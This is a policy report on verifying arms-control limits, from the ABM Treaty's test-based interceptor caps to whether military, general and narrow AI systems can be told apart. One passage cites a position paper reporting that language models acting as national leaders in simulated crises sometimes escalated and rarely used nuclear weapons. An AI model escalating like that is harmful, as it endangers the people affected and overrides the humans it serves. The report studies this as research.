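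THAAD's interceptor reportedly flew at about 2.8 kilometres a second, just under the proposed speed limit. The limit would have ruled out the interceptors the Navy was considering, which flew at between 4 and 4.8 kilometres a second. For a time the United States offered to accept the limit for land-based systems and some naval ones if it could test faster naval interceptors up to six times a year. In 1995, after Republicans had won control of Congress and objected to the talks, it went back to proposing a limit on only the target's speed.

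The United States also stopped waiting for an agreement. In January 1995 it declared THAAD compliant, reversing its earlier assessment, and carried out the first test in April. Podvig argues that if Russia had never joined the talks, it could have complained formally that the test broke the treaty. Because it had joined, it could only accuse the Americans of "ungentlemanly behavior" for testing before the talks had produced a result.

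Each government preferred to judge its own defences by how they had been tested and the other side's by what they might be able to do. In the 1980s American officials worried about the SA-12's possible capabilities, though they had no evidence that the Soviet Union had tested it against a strategic missile. In the 1990s Russian officials raised much the same concern about American interceptors.

### The 1997 agreements

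Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed on the outline at Helsinki in March 1997, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed the agreements in New York that September. The agreements automatically permitted any interceptor with a demonstrated speed of no more than 3 kilometres a second, provided that its owner never tested it against a target faster than 5 kilometres a second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres.

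The Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) applied the same limits on targets to faster interceptors, but staying within those limits didn't automatically make them legal. Each country still had to decide for itself, using the 1978 criteria, whether the interceptors complied with Article VI. The United States had already decided that its fast naval system complied. The negotiators also reused the type rule, under which a missile tested "even once" against a ballistic target counted as an interceptor in all its launches.

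The negotiators banned theatre defence interceptors in space altogether. A strategic missile spends longer above the atmosphere than a regional one, which makes it easier to hit from orbit, so any space-based interceptor that worked against regional missiles would also work against strategic ones. This left no useful difference to observe between the capped interceptors and those that would otherwise have been permitted. The United States gave up little at the time, because it had no plans to build such interceptors.

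Russia got a promise that theatre defences would not pose a "realistic threat" to the other side's strategic forces, advance notice of tests, and data on interceptors' size, propellant and demonstrated speed. It did not get the limits it wanted on numbers, locations or sensors. The United States also declared that it had no plans for certain activities that worried Russia, such as testing against targets with multiple warheads, but it could change these declarations.

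At the signing, Russia's foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, said preventing circumvention would require more work, according to the Arms Control Association's *SCC Parties Sign Agreements On Mulitlateralization, TMD Systems*. An American official said the same day that the deal protected the right to continue current programmes. Both were correct, because the negotiators had settled the status of the slower systems and postponed the argument about the faster ones.

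The agreements never entered into force. All five countries had to approve them, and Clinton planned to send them to the Senate once the Russian parliament had approved START II, a treaty reducing strategic weapons. The parliament approved START II in April 2000, but Clinton left office without submitting the agreements.

His successor, George W. Bush, wanted a defence of the whole country, which the ABM Treaty banned regardless of how a test was defined. Article VI still had some effect in 2001, when the Pentagon postponed missile-defence tests that would have used radars built for other purposes. Its lawyers admitted that the tests were inconsistent with the article, according to Burr. That December Bush gave notice of withdrawal, which took effect on 13 June 2002. Work began on a missile-defence site in Alaska a few days later, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty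 (1972)*.

### Tests or capability?

A limit based on tests misses whatever a system can do beyond its tests. Critics of the 5-kilometre-a-second limit pointed out that an interceptor doesn't stop working when the target goes faster. If a radar detects a warhead 300 kilometres away, the defence has 60 seconds to respond at 5 kilometres a second and about 43 seconds at 7. The shorter time makes interception harder, and strategic warheads may also be harder to detect, but the defence could still hit some of them. Arbatov's *The ABM Treaty and theatre ballistic missile defence* similarly describes the boundary between strategic and theatre missiles as not technically clear-cut.

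An owner can also learn a lot from tests that don't count as ABM tests. Satellites in low orbits move much like warheads in the middle of their flight, and neither government treated every test against a satellite as a test in an ABM mode. Better tracking data from satellite sensors could also improve an interceptor whose tests had all been legal, and the 1997 terms did not restrict those sensors.

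Later events gave the Russian concern some support. In November 2020 the US Navy destroyed a target representing an intercontinental missile with an SM-3 Block IIA, a much-improved successor to the naval interceptors of the 1990s. The Pentagon had designed the interceptor to stop intermediate-range missiles, and this was its first test against an intercontinental one. But the ABM Treaty would have forbidden the test, and without a test the Pentagon would have had much less reason to rely on the interceptor against intercontinental missiles.

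A limit based on capability would have covered the missing cases, but it would also have banned useful defences that posed little threat to Russia. The Navy wanted fast interceptors partly because they fly further in the time available and so can protect a larger area, even against slow missiles. The Russian speed limit would have banned these interceptors. A limit on what a defence could hit would have covered any effective defence against the CSS-2, even one that performed badly against modern strategic missiles.

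Each side also tends to overestimate the other's capability. CIA's *Foretesting Soviet ABM Systems* describes how American military planners, to be safe, credited foreign weapons with the greatest capability they could possibly have. Judging compliance this way would make many ordinary air defences count as violations, though the approach may be sensible when preparing for a war. Some American critics of the 1997 agreements feared a related problem, that their own government would "dumb down" its defences to avoid arguments with Russia.

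Russia's proposed speed limit was more practical than a general ban on capability because the other side could measure speed. But the measurements would have come from tests, in which an owner could have flown an interceptor below its full speed. The 1997 negotiators accepted this weakness when they sorted interceptors by demonstrated speed.

A test-based limit works best when the gap between the permitted task and the capped one is wide, because a system that only just stays within the limit is then still far from dangerous. In 1972 there was a wide gap between shooting down aircraft and shooting down strategic missiles. By the 1990s the United States wanted to be allowed to stop missiles that flew at 5 kilometres a second, when strategic missiles flew at 7. The ABM negotiators could have restored the gap only by forbidding defences that the United States was determined to build. Developers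 can also upgrade AI models, so a test ban for them would need a gap like the one in 1972 between the abilities it permitted and those it capped.

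## What must a marker do to be worth writing into a treaty, and why is AI a hard case?

SALT II's definition of a functionally related observable difference (FROD) covered only function and visibility. Later disputes turned on matters that it left out, such as how easily an owner could undo a change. No treaty gives a complete list of what a marker needs, so the five tests below are this report's own summary of the treaty record:

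1. The marker has a direct connection with the capped ability.
2. The other side can see it.
3. Reversing it is slow or costly.
4. Showing it reveals few other secrets.
5. It stays valid as the technology improves.

A marker can do well on some of these and badly on others. Militias often mount heavy machine guns on pickup trucks. The gun makes the truck a weapon, and anyone can see it, but as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception*, the owner can take it off and go back to carrying goods to market. Warships between the world wars were much harder to disguise. They had large guns and heavy armour, which merchant ships lacked, and shipyards built them by different methods. The governments that limited their navies in 1922 and 1930 could therefore rely on their own intelligence services and did without inspections.

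Visible differences sometimes appear without anyone planning them. By 1962 American intelligence had found the main Soviet space-launch sites, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for its military missiles. When the United States tried to negotiate a missile freeze in 1964, it asked to inspect both kinds of site, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles were going into underground silos, while Soviet space rockets had become larger and still flew from well-known pads. The United States then stopped asking for inspections. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this change happened because military missiles and space launches had come to need different equipment, and that better satellites had little to do with it.

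Differences can also disappear. In 1987 several governments agreed to restrict exports of drones that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Smaller drones then became cheap and useful, and by 2012 the restrictions covered only 7 percent of drone systems.

Inspections can make up for some weaknesses in a marker, as New START's negotiators intended for converted bombers, but they also risk exposing secrets. The INF Treaty's negotiators worried that inspectors would use their visits to study other weapons, so they limited the visits to a set period.

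### Vaynman and Volpe's theory

Almost all military technology has some civilian use, so dual use alone can't explain why states control some weapons and not others. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe think two properties matter. *Distinguishability* is how easily others can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on how the two versions look, how they are developed and deployed, and how quickly one can become the other. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends on its range of uses and its cost.

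If a technology is hard to distinguish, a state has to look more closely to catch cheating. If it is also widely used, close inspection is dangerous for the state that allows it, because an inspector checking one system may learn about many others that work the same way or are nearby. Vaynman and Volpe think states can usually manage one of these problems but not both, a combination they call a "dead zone" for arms control.

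They tested this on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Five of these changed so much over time that they split them into two periods, which makes 29 episodes in all. This is how often their results list an agreement of any kind:

| Technology | What the theory expects | Episodes | With an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Few obstacles | 2 | 2 |
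| Easy to distinguish, many uses | Remote monitoring or restricted inspections | 16 | 16 |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Intrusive inspections of a narrow set of activities | 6 | 3 |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses (dead zone) | Almost no agreements | 5 | 1 |

The technologies in the dead zone are cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones (since 2006), space technology (since 1970) and biotechnology (since 1953). The only agreement in this zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

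The best evidence for the theory comes from the talks on anti-satellite weapons, which failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to check that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. It added that disclosures from inspections could create "an unacceptable risk". Bad relations can't fully explain the failures, since the two governments signed SALT II during the first round of these talks.

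### How much can 24 technologies show?

For each technology, Vaynman and Volpe judged every attribute, decided which mattered most, and gave a single grade of high or low. Their codebook makes these steps clear, but a grader who knows how the negotiations ended could easily be biased towards the grade that matches the outcome.

The results suggest that distinguishability matters. States reached an agreement in all 18 episodes where the technology was easy to distinguish, and in only 4 of the 11 where it was hard. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the episodes aren't independent. Four of them come from a single 1990 treaty that limited aircraft, helicopters, armoured vehicles and artillery in Europe. In three others, the victors of a war imposed the limits on the losers.

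The evidence on integration is much thinner. The idea of a dead zone depends on comparing hard-to-distinguish technologies that have few uses with those that have many. States reached agreements in three of six episodes involving technologies with few uses, and in one of five involving those with many. If integration made no difference, a gap at least that large would still turn up about one time in three.

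The grading of chemical and biological weapons makes this worse. Both are graded as hard to distinguish, with few military uses and many civilian ones, yet modern biotechnology is in the dead zone and chemical technology, which has a treaty with intrusive inspections, is outside it. Moving chemical technology into the dead zone would change the comparison to two agreements in five episodes against two in six, which is hardly a difference.

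Motor vehicles are another odd case. Vaynman and Volpe record no attempt to limit them and count this as strong support for the theory. But they treat the lack of agreements on hypersonic weapons and early rifles as neutral because states had other reasons not to want limits, which is surely true of motor vehicles too.

Other explanations also fit the dead zone. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats a weapon's military value as the main influence on whether states want to limit it. It adds that limits are easier to achieve when the rules are clear and few countries need to agree. Drones and cyber weapons are very useful, and many countries can get them, so this account would also predict failure. Five episodes are too few to settle which explanation is right.

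Vaynman and Volpe ask whether outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, but the hardest disputes under SALT II and the ABM Treaty, which gave rise to FRODs, were about telling one military system from another. They grade aircraft as easy to distinguish, which is true of bombers and airliners but was not true of the Backfire. They also treat air defence and missile defence as one technology, so their grades don't reflect the long argument over upgrading air defences into missile defences.

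None of this refutes the theory. The anti-satellite talks show that its mechanism can stop an agreement, but the data can't show that it always will.

### The verdict on AI

Vaynman and Volpe nevertheless conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They expect military and civilian AI systems to look alike, with any signs of their purpose hidden in the code. Telling them apart would require access to their inner workings. Armed forces and companies will use AI in so many other products that states will refuse this access, for fear of what else it might reveal.

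AI is not one of the 24 technologies, and it might not have qualified. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only improve other weapons, and their appendix gives semiconductors and high-performance computers as examples. They grade both as hard to distinguish and widely used, and say that including them would have overstated the support for their theory, because states had little to gain from limiting them. That is a fair reason to leave them out, but it also means that the lack of past agreements on computing is a poor guide to what governments would do if they came to fear AI.

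The verdict also applies specifically to military AI. A monitor checking a cap on the size of training runs, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, would not need to know whether a model was military, but the worry about secrets would remain.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states instead agree on how they use AI and leave its development unrestricted. Other states could then watch for the effects of forbidden actions without inspecting anybody's systems, but they could respond only after the damage was done. This may be tolerable for some uses, though it would be little help against a system dangerous enough to do irreparable harm the first time.

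### Why an AI system is not like a bomber

A government can delete a model's weights and still keep a copy, which it can't do when it scraps a bomber. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A treaty partner would therefore learn very little from counting models, although running a copy on a large scale still takes a lot of chips.

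Copying also makes timing more important. If a state learned of a forbidden bomber after it left the factory, it could still demand that the owner cut it up. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that a monitor who detects a banned training run only after somebody has copied the model gets "information, not a warning". Outsiders may get a copy too. *The dilemma of dual-use AI*, from the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, quotes a warning that AI software can easily leak or be stolen over the internet.

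The hardware doesn't show what it is used for either. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with earlier subjects of arms control and rates its civilian and military sides as "inseparable", since both use the same models, training methods and chips. It rates nuclear technology slightly better because outsiders can observe some of the work of enriching uranium. Daley points out that one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Even a single building may be too large to classify as one unit. According to Lawfare, an online national security publication, more than 90 percent of public data centres rent space to several companies, whose machines may stand inches apart.

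Adding a bomb bay to an airframe takes a factory, but a general AI model can switch tasks as soon as someone types a new instruction, with no change to the chips or the building. The first three tests are therefore hard to meet together for AI, because outsiders can learn little about a model's abilities from the features they can see, and anything that depends on software can be reversed quickly.

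### Is arms control the wrong category?

Some critics draw a broader conclusion. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, call AI arms control a "category error". In their view, arms control works by counting weapons and capping the number. AI is a general-purpose capability that improves many other things, and countries compete over what goes into it: chips, factories, skilled people and electricity. They give the example of one model that writes a legal brief in the morning, a phishing campaign at noon and part of a protein design in the evening, with "no inspectable change in inventory". (An endnote discloses that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section that introduces the category error, from ideas developed in conversation with one of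 the authors.)

They also make the political argument that China would cheat while American courts held the United States to its word, and that limits would mainly slow the country in the lead. This argument would apply to almost any treaty with China, however good its markers were.

The example of the versatile model is a strong objection to any treaty that tries to regulate what people do with a model day by day. It is weaker against limits on inputs, which arms control has dealt with before. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons may enrich uranium if they let inspectors check that it stays in peaceful use. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, chair of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told the White House how inspectors might monitor a centrifuge plant from its perimeter by measuring the electricity and uranium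 going in and the enriched uranium and waste coming out.

The nuclear comparison is limited because nuclear technology has few uses. When West German officials worried in 1967 about Soviet spying through inspections, they were concerned only about the nuclear industry. Inspectors in a large data centre might come across the secrets of many industries and of the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe's objection about secrets is therefore harder to answer than the claim that AI belongs to the wrong category.

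Dodge and Hochberg also weaken their own case by proposing strict export controls to keep advanced chips from China. They say that chips can't be subject to ceilings, but a government has to track who has the chips to keep them from a rival, and enforcing a cap would start with the same information. They admit that some chips get past the present controls. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Smuggling is a problem for a treaty too, and a treaty would be harder to enforce than export controls because it would also require finding out what owners do with the chips they are allowed to keep.

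### Large, physical and few

Nobody can copy a chip the way they copy a file, and the largest data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *AI data centers* that these sites use as much power as small cities and go from empty land to operation in under two years. That is fast for construction but slow enough for satellites to spot the work. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies probably already know where the large ones are.

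AI computing power is more concentrated by owner than by site. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But the 13 large American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* held only about 15 percent of the chips delivered worldwide, measured in H100-equivalents. Many of the rest were presumably in smaller buildings. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that sites below 100 megawatts are easier to miss and could add up to a significant amount.

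Public information is also much better for some countries than for others. Globaia's *The Build-out* reports that only 3 of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's data were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Governments have better satellites and can use other evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking suppliers' records and inspecting building designs for hidden rooms. But it warns that these methods are meant to find AI chips, so they would fail if developers learned to train powerful models on thousands of scattered consumer devices.

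Verifiers must also work out what a building is used for once they have found it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers satellites unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, though cooling equipment may help distinguish a data centre from a factory. Nuclear plants posed the same problem. In 1967, an American official wrote that other countries could often find them unaided, but that "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection".

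Even if a monitor could count every chip and measure every training run, the measurements would become less useful as developers learned to get more ability from the same amount of computation. Daley adds that some models can gain new abilities by using more computation during inference, without a new training run. He defends training-based limits for the near term because a large run needs so much equipment and power that others could notice it before the model is finished. A treaty that used such a limit would need a way to revise it. The ABM Treaty's negotiators found revision very hard once each side had weapons it wanted to protect.

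## Can a military AI system be told from a civilian one?

A limit on training runs applies whatever a model is for, but a limit on military AI depends on the model's use, and studies of such limits define "military" differently. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a position paper of June 2026, covers every AI system that a state's armed forces develop, operate or use. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, asked more narrowly whether software could order a weapon such as a drone to fire without a person. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, considered a ban on all military AI unworkable and wanted states to pick out particular uses. An army's payroll assistant therefore counts as military AI under some definitions but not others.

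Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that in November 2026 the 128 states parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree even on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons.

### Two drones with the same chip

A farmer and an army could use small drones with the same airframe, each running its AI model on board on the same kind of chip. The farmer's drone flies up and down a field while its model looks for diseased plants. The army's drone carries an explosive charge, and its model looks for armoured vehicles.

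| Feature | Crop-survey drone | Targeting drone | Where the difference lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Camera | Camera and explosive charge | Airframe |
| Firing mechanism | None | Fuse and wiring | Airframe |
| Chip | Same | Same | No difference |
| What the model recognises | Diseased plants | Armoured vehicles | Weights |
| Response when it finds one | Records the position | Steers into it | Control software |

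A photograph might show the charge and perhaps the wiring, but none of the items below them in the table. A model for this job might have 10 million weights, which would take up 20 megabytes at two bytes each. Replacing that file over a slow radio link of one megabit per second would take less than three minutes.

The charge shows that the drone is armed, but not that it is autonomous, because a drone that a soldier steers into a tank by video link carries the same charge. In this example, the difference between autonomous and piloted drones is in the software.

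Even the visible difference is easy to reverse. A hand grenade weighs about 400 grams, about as much as a good survey camera, so a farmer's drone can probably lift one. A crop-spraying drone would be even easier to convert, because it is designed to carry and release a load. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to speed up such conversions. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they suggest that a network of farm-monitoring drones could switch to reconnaissance or strikes in hours, because the change would mostly be in software and data.

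### The body of the weapon

In 2023, Lamberth and Scharre proposed that states limit physical features such as size, weight, endurance, payload and warhead, which are easy to see and hard to change, instead of trying to regulate the software. States that feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, for example, would ban all small armed drones, including piloted ones. Lamberth and Scharre point out that Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles, because a limit on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to verify.

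This is the type rule without the exemptions. Checking compliance reveals few secrets, since anyone can already see the outside of a weapon. But armies must give up the piloted version too, which is a much bigger sacrifice than it was in 2023, because small piloted attack drones have since become one of the main weapons of the war in Ukraine. Lamberth and Scharre themselves say that states resist limits on weapons with high military value.

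The approach suits large weapons better. Missile launchers on a warship are visible, and installing them requires a shipyard. But autonomy may remove some of the features that now identify warships and military aircraft, such as crew compartments. Vaynman and Volpe's chapter gives the example of a crewless cargo ship, refitted with missile launchers, that looks like any other cargo ship.

Nobody can steer a drone in flight if it has neither a radio receiver nor a control cable, so it must be following a preset path or choosing its own. A drone with a receiver may also be autonomous, because it can fly without using the receiver.

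Rules about physical form also make evasion easier. Before the First World War, states had outlawed poison gas released from projectiles. At Ypres in 1915, Germany released chlorine from canisters, which Lamberth and Scharre describe as technically allowed. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers avoided this problem by covering lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whatever their power. The ban has held so far, but blinding lasers were never very valuable to armies, so its success may not tell us much about drones.

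### Looking inside the weapon

Mittelsteadt proposed in 2021 that inspectors examine the weapon itself. He expected owners to refuse full access to its code, so he divided the software and electronics into "verification zones", which inspectors could examine, and "quarantine zones", which they could not. Inspectors would assume that every quarantine zone contained AI until the owner proved otherwise, so doubt would count against the owner, as it does under the type rule.

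In a military drone, the part that releases the weapon would be a verification zone, while fuel management could stay secret in a quarantine zone. The inspector would trace every route a command to fire could take to the weapon. If one led from a quarantine zone, AI might be giving the order. The owner could prevent this by leaving the two zones unconnected, or by putting a small, readable program between them to block unauthorised commands. Mittelsteadt also allowed a navigation AI to send target coordinates, but not the order to fire.

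The inspector would keep a *hash* of the code, a short string of characters calculated from it, to detect later changes. Any change to the code produces a different string, and nobody can reconstruct the code from the string. Mittelsteadt also suggested a sensor that learns the normal electromagnetic emissions of the drone's circuits and reports unfamiliar patterns. Researchers funded by the US military had used almost the same method to detect planted malware more than 99 percent of the time. But Mittelsteadt warned that worn circuits, nearby power lines and AI models themselves might cause errors.

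Of the proposals for weapons, this one is the most directly connected to the capped ability. Its weakness is at the far end of the chain of command. On a remotely controlled drone, the order to fire comes in by radio. The inspector can trace it to the receiver but can't confirm that a person sent it, because a program at the ground station could have done so. The verification zone would have to include the ground station and its inputs, which is much more than most armies would want to show. A system in which AI picks the target and a soldier approves it within a second would also pass the inspection.

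Another difficulty, which Lamberth and Scharre raised in 2023, is that the owner can update the software as soon as the inspectors leave. Continuous monitoring would detect this, but it would also flag innocent updates. If an army improved its software on the eve of a war, its rivals might get an alert at a very bad time.

Mittelsteadt's simpler proposal was to look for AI chips. A weapon that has none, and no connection to AI elsewhere, is probably not under AI control. He admitted that an ordinary processor might be enough for a small drone and treated the check as a first pass. Finding an AI chip has also become less informative since then, because phones and laptops now routinely contain them. In the example of the two drones, the inspector would find the same chip in both.

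### Behaviour in exercises

States could also regulate the observable behaviour of autonomous weapons. Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules for how crewless warships behave near other ships, including how an armed one signals that it is about to use force. Other navies could check compliance at sea without learning anything about the code. But the owner can change the behaviour with a software update, and the method doesn't work for systems whose behaviour can't be observed from outside, such as AI that advises nuclear commanders.

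Behaviour is a poorer guide to what a system could do. The ABM Treaty's test ban worked fairly well because missile interceptors needed tests that other states could track. But a developer can test a targeting model on recorded video, in a simulator or indoors, and better simulators will further reduce the need for tests that outsiders can see.

The evidence from exercises is also one-sided, because it can show that drones have an autonomous mode but not that they lack one. Drones that still find their targets after someone jams the radio link have demonstrated autonomy, but if they crash, the owner may have switched the autonomous mode off. An army that wanted to prove it had no such mode would have to open its software to inspectors of the kind Mittelsteadt discusses.

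### Military training data

A targeting model needs examples of targets, so negotiators might try to limit the data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists a possible rule under which states could restrict large models specialised for military purposes by restricting the use of data such as weapons data. It adds that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications. Those applications are outside the scope of its verification methods, which are for computing that uses thousands of high-end chips for months.

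Training the imaginary drone's model might take roughly 10^11 operations per picture. Showing it 100,000 pictures a hundred times each would take 10^18 operations, which a single H100 could do in about an hour at a quarter of its peak speed. Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring training runs at 10^22 operations, ten thousand times as many.

Large models are hard to classify as military or civilian because a small amount of data can adapt them to military use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers it feasible to check a rule on 90 percent of a leading model's training data, but not necessarily on all of it, because a developer could break the rule using only a small amount of computing. Military fine-tuning could easily fit into the unchecked part. A general model will also have learned a lot about weapons from news reports, history books and photographs of tanks, and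 as general models improve, an army has to add less specialized data.

Outsiders can't see training data, and armies have good reason to hide theirs, because an army's pictures of enemy vehicles show what its sensors can detect and from how far away.

### Commercial models on military networks

The US military now uses much the same general models as everyone else. The Pentagon runs commercial models on both classified and unclassified networks, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). At the end of August, Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). An AI chief quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) said Palantir's Maven Smart System has replaced "six, eight, ten"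 older systems for analysing military data.

Maven used Anthropic's models until the company and the Pentagon disagreed over contract terms. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out certain uses connected with mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the models for "all lawful purposes", declared the company a supply-chain risk and began replacing its models, and the two sides went to court. An official said that by September Maven's users had newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok, and that the change had been completed months earlier. Maven kept its military role while switching between models that also have millions of civilian users.

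The military version isn't always the more capable one, either. Another official told Vincent that a task that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home, partly because GenAI.mil did not allow users to build agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves.

The network a model runs on is a poor sign of whether the model is military. In November 2024, Anthropic announced that it had put Claude on a top-secret network so that a US nuclear agency could test whether it would reveal dangerous information, which is closer to safety work than to warfare. A model can also move quickly, since copying two terabytes of weights takes less than half an hour over a ten-gigabit connection. And outsiders can't see what runs on a classified network, while a government that let inspectors in would risk exposing far more than its AI secrets.

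The customer is somewhat easier to identify. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages that The Intercept, an American news site, obtained by suing under an American freedom-of-information law. The pages, many of them heavily redacted, cover July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. But the same contracts cover work ranging from "warfighting" to logistics, so knowing the customer doesn't reveal the use. A government without such a law could also keep its contracts secret, or have a civilian ministry sign them.

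Even a published contract can leave doubt about what was agreed. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that, in one of the documents, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon replied that this was a draft and that they had never agreed to the wording, according to *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (凤凰网, 2026). A Justice Department lawyer had confirmed that the document was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation within hours. A model that rarely refuses military orders would differ functionally from the civilian version, but the difference would be in its weights or filters, like the software lock on the imaginary bomber.

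### A computing limit for armed forces alone

The June 2026 position paper nevertheless proposes to study limits on computing power that would apply only to military AI. It first points to simulated crises in which language models acting as national leaders sometimes escalated suddenly and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. The paper argues that arms control has no method for checking whether a rival's model would do the same, so AI researchers must take a leading role in developing one. Computing power can at least be measured, and a limit that applied only to armed forces would not restrict civilian developers.

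The proposal depends on the hypothesis that computing power is more closely tied to specific risks in military AI than in AI generally. The paper calls for experiments to test this. The targeting drone counts against the hypothesis because it needs very little computing power to be dangerous. The link may be stronger for models that plan campaigns or advise commanders.

A bigger problem is that, under the paper's definition, a commercial model becomes military once armed forces use it. If its whole training run then counts towards the limit, the limit applies to ChatGPT and Gemini, and civilian developers are no longer exempt. If only the armed forces' own computing counts, they can stay under the limit by buying a finished model and fine-tuning it a little. The paper concedes that telling civilian from military AI is technically difficult and that it may be too early for arms control. In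 the meantime, it favours confidence-building measures, such as more openness about military AI research.

### Making a difference on purpose

In 2023, Vaynman and Volpe thought AI was almost impossible to control. They now hope governments will create the missing markers that would distinguish military systems from civilian ones. Their chapter, which Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania commissioned with the research organisation RAND, proposes an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Members would put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on distinct hardware and separate networks, train them on specialised data, and make their decisions easier for people to follow. Auditors would check the results. Companies would join to keep government customers, and countries outside the cartel would have to follow its rules to get advanced military AI.

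They are encouraged that military missiles and space rockets had diverged by the 1970s, which they stress was a policy choice. But the United States and the Soviet Union put their missiles in silos to protect them from attack, so each had its own reason to keep the difference. Armies would have no similar reason to keep a watermark on an AI system, because it doesn't help them fight.

A watermark would mark the capped version, as the wing extensions on cruise-missile B-52s did, but a state could cheat by leaving it off. To catch that, auditors would have to examine systems without watermarks, which means the whole civilian industry. Vaynman and Volpe say in a footnote that the cartel could work only if its rules did not expose companies' secrets in strategically damaging ways, and if cheating brought no large or lasting advantage.

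Distinct hardware is more promising, because changing a chip takes longer than deleting a watermark, and an ordinary commercial chip in a captured weapon would be evidence of a violation. But armies would have to give up the access to commercial models that they have only just acquired. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said in September that he wanted several commercial models because the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week". An army with its own chips, data and networks would find it much harder to keep up.

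## Can a narrow AI system be told from a general one?

If negotiators capped general AI instead of military AI, nobody would need to know who the customer was. The cap would cover a chatbot whether a hospital or an army ran it, and it would not cover a chess program run by either. But a verifier would have to find out how many different things a model can do. Five markers might help: the computation used in training, the kind of training data, the kind of output, the spread of test scores, and how well the model predicts text.

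### One training bill, two models

Engineers estimate the computation in a training run as roughly 6 × number of parameters × number of training items. *Parameters* here means the model's weights. For a language model, the items are *tokens*, pieces of text usually a little shorter than a word. The factor is six because each weight is used in about two operations when the model processes an item, and in about four more when the training program calculates how to adjust the weights.

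Suppose two companies each train a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion items:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

The amount of computation used in training does not distinguish a narrow AI system from a general one. Suppose one company trains a driving model on car-camera recordings cut into small patches, and another uses the same amount of computation to train a language model on text. A thousand H100s running at half their peak speed would finish either job in about 11 days.

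Real narrow and general models have also used similar amounts of compute. By published estimates, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which could only play Go, used between 1.5 and 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP in 2017. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 used about 3.1 × 10^23 in 2020.

The other markers do separate the two imaginary models, but each needs more access:

| Marker | Driving model | Language model | Access a verifier needs |
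|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Number of chips and how long they trained |
| Training data | Road recordings | Text | Supervised access to the data |
| Output | Steering and braking | Text | Permission to run the model |
| Test scores | Good at driving only | Fair to good at many subjects | Permission to run many tests, and confidence that the owner hasn't hidden any abilities |
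| Prediction of ordinary text | Cannot do it | Good | The model's probabilities, and text it has never seen |

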